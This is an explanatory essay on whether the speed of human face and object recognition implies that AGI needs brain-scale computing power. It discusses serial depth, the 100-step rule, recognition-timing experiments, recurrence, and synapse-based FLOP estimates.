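# Fast recognition in the human brain and estimates of the computing power AGI needs

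## The argument from fast recognition, and the terms it needs

A person can pick a friend's face out of a crowd within a fraction of a second of looking at it, even in poor light or at an odd angle. The brain cells that do this, called neurons, are slow compared with electronics. A neuron seldom sends more than a couple of hundred signals a second, while the clock of an ordinary computer chip runs at billions of cycles a second. For several decades, researchers have used what they know about the brain to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to think as well as a person. The machine they have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do about the full range of intellectual work that people do.

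One argument leads from the glance to the machine like this:

1. People recognise a face or an object in a fraction of a second.
2. Neurons are slow.
3. So only a few neural steps can follow one another before the answer is ready.
4. So each step must do a great deal at once.
5. So the total amount of computation is large.
6. So a machine that matches the brain needs comparable hardware.

Different authors supply different parts of the argument. The neuroscientists DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, write that the apparent ease of recognition "belies the computational magnitude of this feat", since the brain picks one object from tens of thousands of possibilities. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) propose that each step of thought is a massively parallel computation, which feeds a slow system that takes one step at a time.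 The roboticist Hans Moravec, writing on Edge, an online magazine of scientific debate, converts the work of the visual system into calculations per second on a computer.

People mostly dispute two of the argument's inferences, the one from the speed of recognition to a large total amount of computation, and the one from the brain's computation to the hardware a machine needs. Either can be wrong even if the other is right. For example, the brain might do an enormous amount of work in a glance, and engineers might still find a way to reach the same answer with less computation.

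### Neurons and the ventral stream

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons. A typical neuron receives signals on branching fibres, the dendrites, and sends them along one long fibre, the axon. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon to the synapses, where the axon's branches connect with other neurons. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event. It usually releases chemicals that push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down, and neuroscientists often summarise the size of the push in a single number, the synaptic weight. To a first approximation, a neuron adds up weighted inputs and fires if the sum is high enough. Carlsmith's survey of brain-based estimates, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), lists other kinds of signalling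 that this sketch leaves out, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells and direct electrical junctions.

Visual signals travel from the retina through a relay in the middle of the brain to the first visual area of the cortex, V1, and on through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex. This chain of areas, called the ventral stream, supports the recognition of objects and faces. In the usual description, given in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, neurons in V1 respond to edges in a small patch of the view, neurons in V4 respond to the curvature of an object's boundary, and neurons in inferior temporal cortex respond to more complex shapes over a larger area.

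The friend's face almost never produces the same pattern on the retina twice, because distance, angle, lighting and background change. The ventral stream has to treat these patterns as one face while distinguishing them from those of other faces. DiCarlo and colleagues call this the invariance problem and regard it as the crux of recognition. They point out that if every object always produced the same pattern, it would be easy to tell a nearly unlimited number of objects apart, and that machines already outperform people in artificial worlds of that sort.

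### Depth, width and total work

The usual unit for comparing brains with machines is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in floating-point form (a computer's version of scientific notation). A task requires some total number of FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. If recognising an image takes 10^10 FLOP (ten billion) and the answer has to come within a tenth of a second, the machine must perform 10^11 FLOP/s. These figures describe the arithmetic a computer would need to do to perform the same task as a brain, whether or not neurons do floating-point arithmetic. They cover only part of what the computer would need, and Carlsmith assumes throughout that it also has enough memory, and can move data around fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy.

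A figure in FLOP combines serial depth and width, which must be kept separate in the argument from fast recognition. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another before an answer is ready. Width is the number of operations done at the same time within one step. Total work, the number of operations in the whole task, is roughly depth times width.

Blelloch and Maggs illustrate this in *Parallel Algorithms* with the sum of sixteen numbers. Keeping a running total takes fifteen additions that must be done one after another, so the depth is fifteen. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes eight additions at once, then four, then two, then one. The work is still fifteen additions, but the depth is four.

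Now take two computations that are both 100 steps deep, on hardware whose units need 5 milliseconds for each operation.

| | Narrow computation | Wide computation |
|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | 100 steps | 100 steps |
| Width | 10 | 10^9 |
| Total work | 1,000 operations | 10^11 operations |
| Time, with 10^9 units | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Time, with 1,000 units | 0.5 seconds | about 6 days |

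The wide computation does a hundred million times as much work, but it finishes at the same time on hardware with a billion units. With only 1,000 units, each step would take a million rounds, which is why the computation would take the six days. Brent's theorem, which Blelloch and Maggs prove, gives the general rule that a computation with total work W and depth D, spread over P processors, takes a time that grows no faster than W/P + D. With enough processors, W/P becomes negligible and depth alone determines the time.

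So we cannot distinguish the two computations by timing them. A fast answer from slow parts limits depth. Multiplying that limit by the number of operations the hardware can do at once gives an upper bound on the work done in a glance, but no lower bound. The inference from "few steps" to "each step must do a great deal" therefore depends on an unstated assumption that recognition takes a lot of work by any method. Under that assumption, few steps do imply great width, but the timing is not evidence for the large total, which was assumed from the start.

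Support for a large total has to come from elsewhere. DiCarlo and colleagues point to the invariance problem and to the amount of tissue involved. About half of the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) in non-human primates handles vision, which they take as a sign of how complex object recognition is. This evidence is fairly indirect. As they note, animals also use vision to track moving objects, avoid obstacles and guide the hand, so recognition accounts for only part of that half. An animal may also devote more tissue to a job than the job requires.

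Depth is also hard to define, because it depends on what counts as a step. A philosophy course page at the University of Hong Kong gives the example of pressing a "print" button, which is one step for the user and many for the machine that prints the letters. Similarly, a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs before it fires takes one neural step, but a computer adding those inputs in pairs would need a chain of ten additions.

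The total work a task takes can also depend on how many steps are available. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) object that machine learning research commonly reports computation as one number, as if depth and width were interchangeable. In their example, a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, because each blank in the hard one depends on the others. They note that for some problems, a network with fewer layers needs exponentially more width. If recognition were like that, slow neurons with time for only a few steps would have to do more total work to recognize a face than fast hardware that can take many steps. Recognition may not be like that, since Liu and colleagues are concerned with problems such as colliding particles, planning and mathematical questions.

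### What the brain does and what a machine needs

Suppose that somebody did establish how much work the brain does in a glance. The hardware for a machine would still be open, because discussions of "the brain's computing power" often run together three quantities:

- what the brain does, that is, the spikes and synaptic events that actually occur;
- what would suffice to imitate it, in FLOP, on a given kind of computer;
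- the least that any method needs to perform the same task.

Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference between an amount that is enough and the minimum needed. If the only known bridge over a river is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build one, but we can't tell from this how much lower the minimum might be. If the bridge is made of steel instead, a builder can still work out how many bricks would do the same job. But it is unclear what it means to ask how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel, and Carlsmith thinks the same is true of asking how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to the brain.

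The brain could still be a fair guide to the minimum computing power that some tasks need. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

Imitating a device part by part can take far more computation than directly computing what the device computes. The extra computation is called emulation overhead. The AI researcher Byrnes (2023) gives an example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, while the simulated chip multiplies them. The simulation is slower by orders of magnitude. The overhead depends on how exact the copy has to be. In an example that Byrnes added in 2025, the Super Nintendo,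 a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Rough software copies of it ran well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, but a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful copy struggled to make it keep up on a PC with a clock a thousand times faster than the console's.

The choice of grain works in much the same way for brains. Moravec's figures on Edge are for a fairly coarse imitation, in which a few hundred thousand calculations per second do the job of a few hundred neurons. He writes that representing every neuron would take more computing power, "maybe a lot". But engineers would not have to search for efficient algorithms, because they could copy the wiring without understanding it if they had a wiring diagram and good models of neurons.

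The estimate also depends on the type of machine. Byrnes regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound for running an AGI, based on the rate of synaptic events in the brain. A reader of Byrnes's post replied that imitating the brain on graphics chips, the usual hardware for AI, would need closer to 10^17. These chips reach their top speed only on dense grids of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. A grid that covered them would need at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses, most of them zero, and the chip would have to process all 10^15 entries a hundred times a second. The two hardware estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, even though Byrnes and the reader agree fairly closely on how many synaptic events occur.

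### Running a system and training it

The glance at the station uses a system that has already learned its task. Running compute (or inference compute) is the number of operations such a system needs to do a task, and training compute is the number used to produce the system by learning. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but its training took about 10^19, as Carlsmith reports, a billion times as much. Since training consists largely of running the system repeatedly, a system that needs a lot of compute to run usually needs a lot to train.

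The argument from fast recognition concerns only running compute. Recognising the friend's face takes a moment, but the visual system that does it had years of practice, and evolution shaped it before that. Hardware that can run an AGI could therefore be far less powerful than the hardware needed to create one. The size of this difference is hard to estimate from the brain. Byrnes finds that the ratio of training to running compute is about ten million times lower when estimated from brains than when extrapolated from language models, and has no great explanation for the gap.

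### The rival positions

One view is that recognition is a massive computation, which the brain finishes in time only because billions of neurons work at once. Moravec argues on Edge that sight and hearing involve weighing thousands or millions of hypotheses against a huge amount of raw data. Others hold that the brain mostly looks up answers it stored earlier, so recognition takes little computing at the moment it happens and mainly needs memory, which a count of FLOP leaves out. A third view is that the necessary computation is modest and the brain does it inefficiently, with slow parts and roundabout methods. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI running on a home computer from 1995.

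## How fast people recognise things, and how many steps that allows

All of these views have to fit the same measured times. Timing how quickly someone presses a button after seeing a picture overstates recognition time, because the result includes the time needed to make the movement. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, avoided this problem by recording voltages on the scalp while people looked at photographs. Each photograph appeared for 20 milliseconds (ms), and the subjects had to respond only if it contained an animal. They had never seen any of the photographs before, and they were correct about 94% of the time.

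Thorpe and colleagues compared the average voltage on trials with and without an animal in the picture. About 150 ms after the picture appeared, a negative voltage developed at the front of the head only on the trials without an animal. The brain must have begun to separate the two kinds of picture by then, so the researchers concluded that the visual processing for this task can take less than 150 ms.

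The 150 ms figure does not show that the brain had sorted every picture by then, because the two averages can diverge when it has sorted only some of them. Nobody had responded yet at 150 ms, and the earliest button responses in tasks of this kind come at about 250 ms. Participants also had to detect only a broad category, and people need more time to tell that a photograph contains a greyhound than to tell that it contains an animal.

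Practice does not shorten the time. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A Limit to the Speed of Processing in Ultra-Rapid Visual Categorization*, trained people on one set of photographs for three weeks. Afterwards, the participants sorted new photographs just as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers infer that the signal must pass through stages that training cannot compress.

To study how long each stage of visual processing needs a picture, Bacon-Macé, Macé and colleagues (2005), in *The time course of visual processing*, showed sixteen subjects photographs for a single frame of 6.25 ms each. They followed each photograph with a mask, a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that interrupts processing of the photograph. When the mask began 6 ms after the photograph, the subjects did no better than chance. At 12 ms they did better than chance. They were right 85.6% of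 the time at 44 ms and 91.4% at 106 ms, close to the 93% that people had reached in an earlier experiment without a mask.

The scalp signals still diverged at about 150 ms, and an earlier mask mainly made the difference between them smaller, so 44 ms isn't the time recognition takes. The visual system seems to work like an assembly line, in which each stage needs roughly 40 ms of input and passes on partial results as it gets them. Early stages can then start on a second picture while later stages are still processing the first. Bacon-Macé and colleagues mention an experiment in which people detected pictures in a stream of 75 a second, which leaves less than 15 ms for each. Counting everything the ventral stream could do in 150 ms as the processing of a single glance may therefore be an overestimate, because each stage works on that picture for only part of the time.

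### Finding a face and knowing whose it is

People can move their eyes sooner than their fingers. In one task, two pictures appear at once, to the left and right of where the subject is looking, and the subject makes a saccade (a quick jump of the eyes) towards the one that contains the target. Saccades towards an animal can start after 120 to 130 ms. Crouzet, Kirchner and Thorpe (2010), in *Fast saccades towards faces*, found that the earliest reliable saccades towards human faces began after only 100 to 110 ms, and that the average for faces was roughly 140 ms. The subjects could not fully control these movements. Even when they were trying to look at a vehicle, their fast saccades tended to go to the face beside it.

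A hundred milliseconds has to cover preparing the eye movement as well as seeing the picture. In *Low-level cues and ultra-fast face detection* (2011), Crouzet and Thorpe say this does not seem to leave enough time for even one pass through the ventral stream. They suspected that people were using a simpler cue, the amplitude spectrum, which describes how much contrast a picture has at each level of detail and in each orientation, but not where anything is. When they evened out the spectra of their pictures, how well subjects detected faces changed significantly. The fastest responses may therefore depend partly on a rough statistical cue, which could be extracted with much less computation than recognising a friend requires.

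Identifying a person takes more processing than detecting a face. Campbell and Tanaka (2024), in *Fast saccades to faces during the feedforward sweep*, describe a view in which the first wave of visual activity builds a coarse representation that later processing refines. Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gobbini (2015), in *Familiar Face Detection in 180ms*, used the eye-movement task to time one such refinement. They paired the faces of people the subjects knew personally with those of strangers. The subjects made reliable saccades to the familiar faces at 180 ms, about 80 ms later than the earliest saccades to faces in general. When they had to look at the stranger instead, they did no better than chance.

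Even this is less than identifying a friend in a crowd, since a face can seem familiar before one knows whose it is. The eyes moved 30 to 70 ms before the earliest scalp signal known to differ between familiar and unfamiliar faces, so the brain can evidently distinguish them before electrodes on the head detect the difference. For the same reason, the 150 ms figure for animals is best treated as an upper limit.

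### The 100-step rule

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used times like these to set a limit on how the brain could be computing. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, give the derivation in a few lines. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to take in signals and respond. If we take 5 ms for the neuron:

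500 ms ÷ 5 ms per step = 100 steps

The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, concluded that the brain cannot work like a conventional computer, which fetches and carries out one instruction after another. Such a machine built from neurons would be many orders of magnitude too slow.

The same division works for the other tasks. A slower neuron allows fewer steps, so the table gives the limit for two speeds.

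| Task and measure | Time | Steps at 5 ms | Steps at 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest eye movement towards a face | 100 ms | 20 | 10 |
| Earliest eye movement towards an animal | 120 ms | 24 | 12 |
| Scalp signal separates animal from non-animal pictures | 150 ms | 30 | 15 |
| Eye movement towards a familiar face | 180 ms | 36 | 18 |
| Earliest button response to an animal | 250 ms | 50 | 25 |
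| Naming a picture | 500 ms | 100 | 50 |

All of these times except the scalp signal's include preparing a movement, so even fewer steps are left for seeing.

The wiring of the visual system allows a separate estimate. The voltage in the 1996 experiment appeared at the front of the head. To get there, a signal passes through three neurons in the retina and one in the relay, then through V1, V2, V4, two parts of inferior temporal cortex, and the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead. If it crosses two layers of neurons in each of these six cortical areas, the chain is 3 + 1 + 12 = 16 neurons long. Each neuron then has about 9 ms of the 150 ms, including the time a spike takes to travel down the axon. The assumption of two layers is rough, but the measured time fits the wiring fairly well, leaving little time for extra steps.

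Both calculations limit only serial depth. Feldman and colleagues use the size of the brain to limit width. They give the example of a method that needs a separate unit for every possible line between two points on the retina. With a million fibres coming from each eye, that makes roughly 10^12 units, ten times as many as the brain has neurons. But the brain's size also gives only an upper limit, so finding out how much of the available width a glance uses requires counting the neurons and synapses at work.

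Critics of the rule have used the uncertainty about what counts as a step. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defend the view that the mind works by applying rules to symbols, as a conventional program does. They reply that arguments from speed concern how the brain implements a mental process, and leave open what the process is. A program that would be far too slow on neurons if it ran one instruction at a time might run well on them in some other arrangement. They also doubt that the firing of a neuron is always the event to count, and so conclude that the 100-step constraint "excludes nothing". If smaller events inside a neuron also do some of the computing, far more than 100 steps could fit into half a second.

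Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, use an example to argue that the rule excludes some methods even if the length of a step is very uncertain. One way to add two numbers is to repeatedly take 1 from the second and add it to the first until the second reaches zero. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in less than a second, but this method would need a million steps. Even if the true limit were 10,000 steps, a hundred times higher than Feldman and Ballard thought, the method would still take too many steps.

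The rule excludes less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It counts against any long chain of steps that depend on one another, whether the steps manipulate symbols or add up weighted inputs. The philosopher Ron Mallon, whose lecture notes are the source of the "print" button example, points out that a symbol-processing system could also do many operations at once.

### Whether the brain looks the answer up

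Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later a research institute for brain theory, took the 100-step rule much further. In *On Intelligence*, he and Blakeslee consider a person who has half a second to say whether a photograph contains a cat. In that time, the signal can pass through at most 100 neurons. The usual reply is that billions of neurons work in parallel, which they consider a fallacy. A hundred workers can carry a hundred stone blocks across a desert at once, but if the crossing takes a million steps, each worker still has to walk a million steps, and hiring more workers won't shorten the journey. Similarly, they argue, no parallel computer, however large, could do anything useful in 100 steps. They conclude that the brain must be doing something other than computing: "it retrieves the answers from memory".

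A task has a serial depth of a million if it takes a million steps no matter how many people share the work. Many useful computations need far fewer steps in sequence, such as adding up a long list of numbers in pairs, and recognition seems to be one of them. In *A Neuromorphic Approach to Computer Vision*, Serre and Poggio describe a model of the ventral stream that consists of a short chain of layers. Some units compare a patch of the picture with a template, and others pool the results over slightly different positions and sizes. The model computes its answer in a single pass from the first layer to the last. It did about as well as people at telling animal from non-animal photographs, with roughly 90% correct on the least cluttered pictures.

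New pictures are another difficulty for the memory account. The subjects in 1996 had never seen the photographs, so they couldn't have stored answers for them. Other subjects practised with particular pictures for three weeks, and remembering those pictures didn't make them any faster. Hawkins and Blakeslee acknowledge the problem. They describe artificial memories that can complete a face from half of it or from a pair of eyes, but fail completely if every dot in the picture moves five pixels to the left. They think the brain avoids this by storing patterns in an invariant form, which stays the same when the face moves, turns or changes size. They consider how the cortex produces that form one of the biggest mysteries in science. This is the same invariance problem as before, and the brain has to solve it before it can begin the lookup.

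The lookup also takes computation. Suppose that memory holds 100,000 patterns, each described by 1,000 numbers, and that the brain has already put the new picture in the right form. The simplest way to find the closest match is as follows.

1. Multiply each number in the new pattern by the matching number in every stored pattern. This takes 10^8 multiplications, which can all happen at once.
2. For each stored pattern, add up its 1,000 products in pairs. This takes about 10^8 additions in all, in 10 steps.
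3. Find the largest of the 100,000 totals with a knock-out contest, in 17 steps.

With enough units working in parallel, the search takes 28 steps, or 140 ms at 5 ms a step. That is short enough for a single glance and well within the 100-step rule, but the search still takes about 200 million operations. A memory that handled changes in position and size by storing each pattern at 100 positions and 10 sizes would need a thousand times as many. These figures show only that retrieving an answer from memory can take very few steps and still require a lot of arithmetic. They are not estimates for the brain, because cleverer methods can skip most of the comparisons.

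The memory account is still partly right, but it cannot explain how the brain recognises objects at new positions and sizes. Researchers trained monkeys to recognise unfamiliar wire shapes, like bent paperclips, at one position and size. According to Serre and Poggio, neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex then responded to the same shapes at positions and sizes the animals had not seen. Rotation in depth is different, because a picture of a face from the front does not determine how it looks in profile. The model has to learn the effects of rotation separately for each object or category, and Serre and Poggio suggest that the brain recognises faces at any angle by combining units tuned to different stored examples. If so, the brain handles changes in position and size by computation, but relies on remembered views for rotation in depth.

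Hawkins and Blakeslee also use a water bed to explain how a stored answer could fit a new situation. When somebody sits on the bed, the pillows move to new heights without any calculation, because the heights follow from the physical properties of the water and plastic. Hawkins and Blakeslee think the cortex adjusts its memories in a loosely similar way, and they may be right. But a computer would have to calculate the pillows' heights, and a computer reproducing what the cortex does would likewise have to calculate the adjustments. If the brain retrieves stored answers, much of the effort may move from the moment of recognition to the years of learning, but an estimate of the hardware needed still has to include the operations that remain.

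### One forward sweep or several passes

The estimate of 16 neurons assumed feedforward processing, in which signals go up the ventral stream once and do not come back. The cortex also has recurrent connections, which run back to earlier areas or sideways within one area. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (2025), every forward connection in the ventral stream has one or more recurrent connections running alongside it.

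Much of the evidence for a single sweep comes from timing. Serre and Poggio report recordings from monkeys in which small groups of neurons in inferior temporal cortex carried enough information for several recognition tasks about 100 ms after the picture appeared. As little as 12.5 ms of activity was enough to read that information out. The masking experiment also supports a single sweep. People got more than 85% of the pictures right even though a mask arrived 44 ms after each picture. The mask should disrupt any later exchange between the early visual areas and the higher ones, because the early areas are by then processing the mask.

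Neither result rules out short feedback loops. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014) notes that feedback can affect the area just below within about 10 ms, so there may be time for some of it even in the fastest responses. The paper suggests that feedback helps pick the strongest of several competing signals, a basic operation in models of recognition, but agrees that recognising clear pictures seems to be mostly feedforward.

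Both people and Serre and Poggio's model did worse as the background became more cluttered, which the two researchers regard as a key limitation of a purely feedforward design. According to *Beyond core object recognition* (2019), one sweep is largely enough to recognise an object despite changes in position, size and rotation, but the brain also needs recurrent processing when something else partly hides the object. Kar and colleagues reported in the same year that the monkey's inferior temporal cortex takes longer to reach a solution for some images than for others. The images that took longer tended to be ones that purely feedforward artificial networks get wrong.

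People also show signs of the extra processing. For *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* (2018), researchers showed people pictures in a very fast stream and tracked the brain's response through its magnetic field. When they cut the viewing time, the first wave of activity peaked earlier, as one would expect if the next picture was interrupting it, but information about the object's category peaked later. That delay is hard to explain with a single sweep of processing. The researchers' explanation is that recurrent activity, which they traced to the early visual cortex, takes extra time to make up for the poor initial response.

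*Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* (2018) gives another reason to doubt that the brain processes an image in a single pass. Neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex keep changing their response while it looks at a picture that does not change. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) combines scalp recordings from 31 people with brain scans from 27. It finds recurrent effects first in the early visual cortex and then in a higher region that responds to objects, where recurrent activity shifts the neural response from moderately complex features to more complex ones.

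Feedback does not raise the step limit, because a loop between two areas also takes time. At 5 ms a step, 150 ms allows at most 30 steps, whichever direction they run. But feedback can send a signal through the same neurons more than once, so the length of the chain of areas is no longer a reliable guide to the number of steps. If a hard picture takes five passes through the same neurons, a machine that copies the process has to carry out about five times as many operations as it would for one pass. An estimate based on a single forward pass is therefore reasonable for a clear photograph of an animal, but probably too low for a friend half hidden in a crowd.

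### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the information in a single choice between two equally likely options. A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. The paper lists similar rates for other activities. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Object recognition is among the fastest, at 30 to 50 bits per second.

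Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather about 10^8 times as much information as behaviour uses. They calculate that each of the six million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or around 1.6 billion in total, and ask why the brain needs billions of neurons to process 10 bits per second.

The low rate of human output does not show that a machine could do the same job with very little computing. Bits of output measure how many alternatives a person has chosen between, not how much computation the choice took. At 30 to 50 bits per second, half a second of object recognition yields 15 to 25 bits. Fifteen bits are enough to single out one of about 33,000 objects, a task that DiCarlo and colleagues consider very hard. The subjects who sorted animal photographs gave one bit per picture. Tossing a coin also yields one bit, as does working out whether a 300-digit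 number is prime, which takes far more computation.

The size of the input doesn't measure how much work the brain does, either. A system that kept one pixel in a million and ignored the rest would discard information on the same scale as the brain does, with almost no computation. The visual system has to be more selective, because which parts of a picture matter depends on what is in it. How much work that selection takes is unknown, and it can't be worked out from the billion bits going in and the ten coming out. Zheng and Meister think there are plausible explanations for the large number of neurons in what they call the "outer" brain, which handles the fast and detailed signals of the senses and muscles. They cannot explain why the "inner" brain, which works with the few bits that control behaviour, needs so many as well.

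## How much neural activity one glance involves

The timing experiments limit how many steps fit into a glance. To find out how much happens in each step, somebody has to count neurons and synapses, which Carlsmith does for the whole brain. The result is a mechanistic estimate, meaning that Carlsmith counts the brain's parts and events, assigns each a cost in FLOP and adds up the costs. (A functional estimate starts instead from a machine that does the job of one part of the brain.)

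The method depends on a simplification, which is that a program can leave out most of a neuron's inner chemistry if it reproduces the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A process inside the neuron can affect what a person does only by changing those signals.

### Synaptic events per second

An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the whole brain has 10^14 to 10^15. How often a spike arrives at each synapse is less certain. Neurons in living brains usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second, but some can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power used roughly that rate as the average.

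Even the average from those recordings may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent" cells that rarely fire.

Energy also limits firing. Each spike lets charged atoms cross the neuron's membrane, and the cell then uses energy to pump them back. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated from this energy use that the human cortex can sustain an average of 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron. When he chose every assumption to minimize the energy per spike, his estimate rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

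Carlsmith gives the energy argument the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10^13 synaptic events per second

10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second = 10^15 synaptic events per second

The experts Carlsmith interviewed tended to assume that neurons average 1 to 10 spikes per second. If the true average were 10, the upper figure would rise tenfold, but Lennie's result would have to be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

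### The sum for one glance

Suppose that the visual cortex makes up 18% of the human neocortex, and that it has the same share of the brain's synaptic events. In the 150 ms that people need to begin telling animal pictures from others, it then handles:

(10^13 to 10^15 events per second) × 0.18 × 0.15 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^13 events

One glance involves between 300 billion and 30 trillion synaptic events. If each step takes 5 ms, a 150 ms glance has time for 30 steps, with about 10 billion to 1 trillion events in each. So the brain does a great deal of work in parallel during a glance, as the argument from fast recognition requires. But most of the visual cortex is quiet. At these firing rates, the number of spikes arriving at synapses during the glance is only 1.5% to 15% of the number of synapses.

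The estimate depends on several assumptions, and the 18% share for vision affects it least. In non-human primates, about half of the neocortex handles vision, and using that share instead would raise the estimate less than threefold.

The assumption that events are spread evenly over the brain is more doubtful. The cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the head that is important for movement, has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and perhaps a small share of its synapses. We can avoid this problem by starting from the cortex alone. It has 10 to 20 billion neurons, so 18% of them is roughly 3 billion. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each and the same firing rates, they would handle 5 × 10^10 to 5 × 10^12 events in 150 ms, about a sixth of the first result. This difference is small compared with the hundredfold width of either range, and it would be smaller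 still if cortical neurons have more synapses than the average neuron.

Using an average firing rate could instead make the estimate for a glance too low. A neuron that averages one spike per second would fire in only about one in seven glances of 150 ms, but one that responds strongly to the picture might fire at 100 spikes per second and produce 15 spikes in that time. Lennie's limit applies to averages over long periods, so it does not rule out a short burst in the visual cortex when a picture appears. If all the neurons there briefly averaged 10 spikes per second, the upper figure would be 3 × 10^14.

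The sum also includes activity that serves other uses of vision or other pictures, so it may overstate what recognising this one picture takes.

A middle estimate is that a glance involves about 10^12 (a trillion) synaptic events. This assumes 240 trillion synapses, a figure from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that Carlsmith cites, along with Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second and the same 18%.

### What one synaptic event costs

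To convert events to FLOP, we need to know how many FLOP each event takes. A computer can copy the effect of a spike by adding the synaptic weight to a running total for the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. Most of the estimates that Carlsmith collects put the information stored at a synapse at about five bits or less, so he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be adequate for this addition, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

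Real synapses are more complicated. A spike sometimes releases no chemical, and the chance of release at a single site varies from under 10% to over 90%. Simulating this should take little computation if the program only has to draw a random number, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that it is an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complex ways. The effect on the receiving neuron also takes time to build up and fade, and Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to track it over 20 ms. Carlsmith's upper estimate is 100 FLOP per synaptic event, which covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves a margin for whatever else the simple account omits. With a lower estimate of 1 FLOP, simulating synaptic events takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP for one glance.

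Byrnes argues for the lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He cites a proposal that the dendrites of cortical neurons process their inputs with what he sums up as "basically just some ANDs and ORs". Such operations would take much less than one FLOP per event, though he suspects that dendrites do other things too.

People also disagree about whether to count computation at synapses between spikes. Carlsmith counts it only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, which at 1 ms per step comes to 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Each synapse receives only 0.1 to 1 spike per second, so there are 1,000 to 10,000 times as many updates as synaptic events. The extra updates are unnecessary if a synapse's weight stays the same until the next spike. They would be necessary if synapses were constantly computing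 something between spikes, and Carlsmith acknowledges that his totals rely heavily on the assumption that they are not.

### What one neuron costs

A simulation also has to calculate when each neuron fires, which takes roughly as much computation as handling the synapses. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the simulation typically recalculates each neuron's state a thousand times a second or more, while each synapse receives a spike only about once a second or less.

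The computing power needed depends on which model of a neuron is good enough. Artificial neural networks use a very simple unit that adds up its inputs and returns the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from the 1950s, uses equations to describe the flow of charged atoms through channels in the neuron's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich later devised a model with only two equations, which he says can reproduce the main firing patterns of real cortical neurons, including firing that slows down while the input stays the same.

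The table shows how much computation each model requires for the whole brain, with 10^11 neurons, and for one glance, with 3 billion neurons in the visual cortex working for 150 ms. The deep network in the last row comes from an attempt to imitate a single neuron.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per neuron per ms | Whole brain, FLOP/s | One glance, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, updated every 10 ms | 0.1 | 10^13 | 5 × 10^10 |
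| Izhikevich | 13 | 10^15 | 6 × 10^12 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 10^17 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 10^7 | 10^21 | 5 × 10^18 |

The choice of model changes the estimate by a factor of a hundred million, far more than uncertainty about synapse counts or firing rates does.

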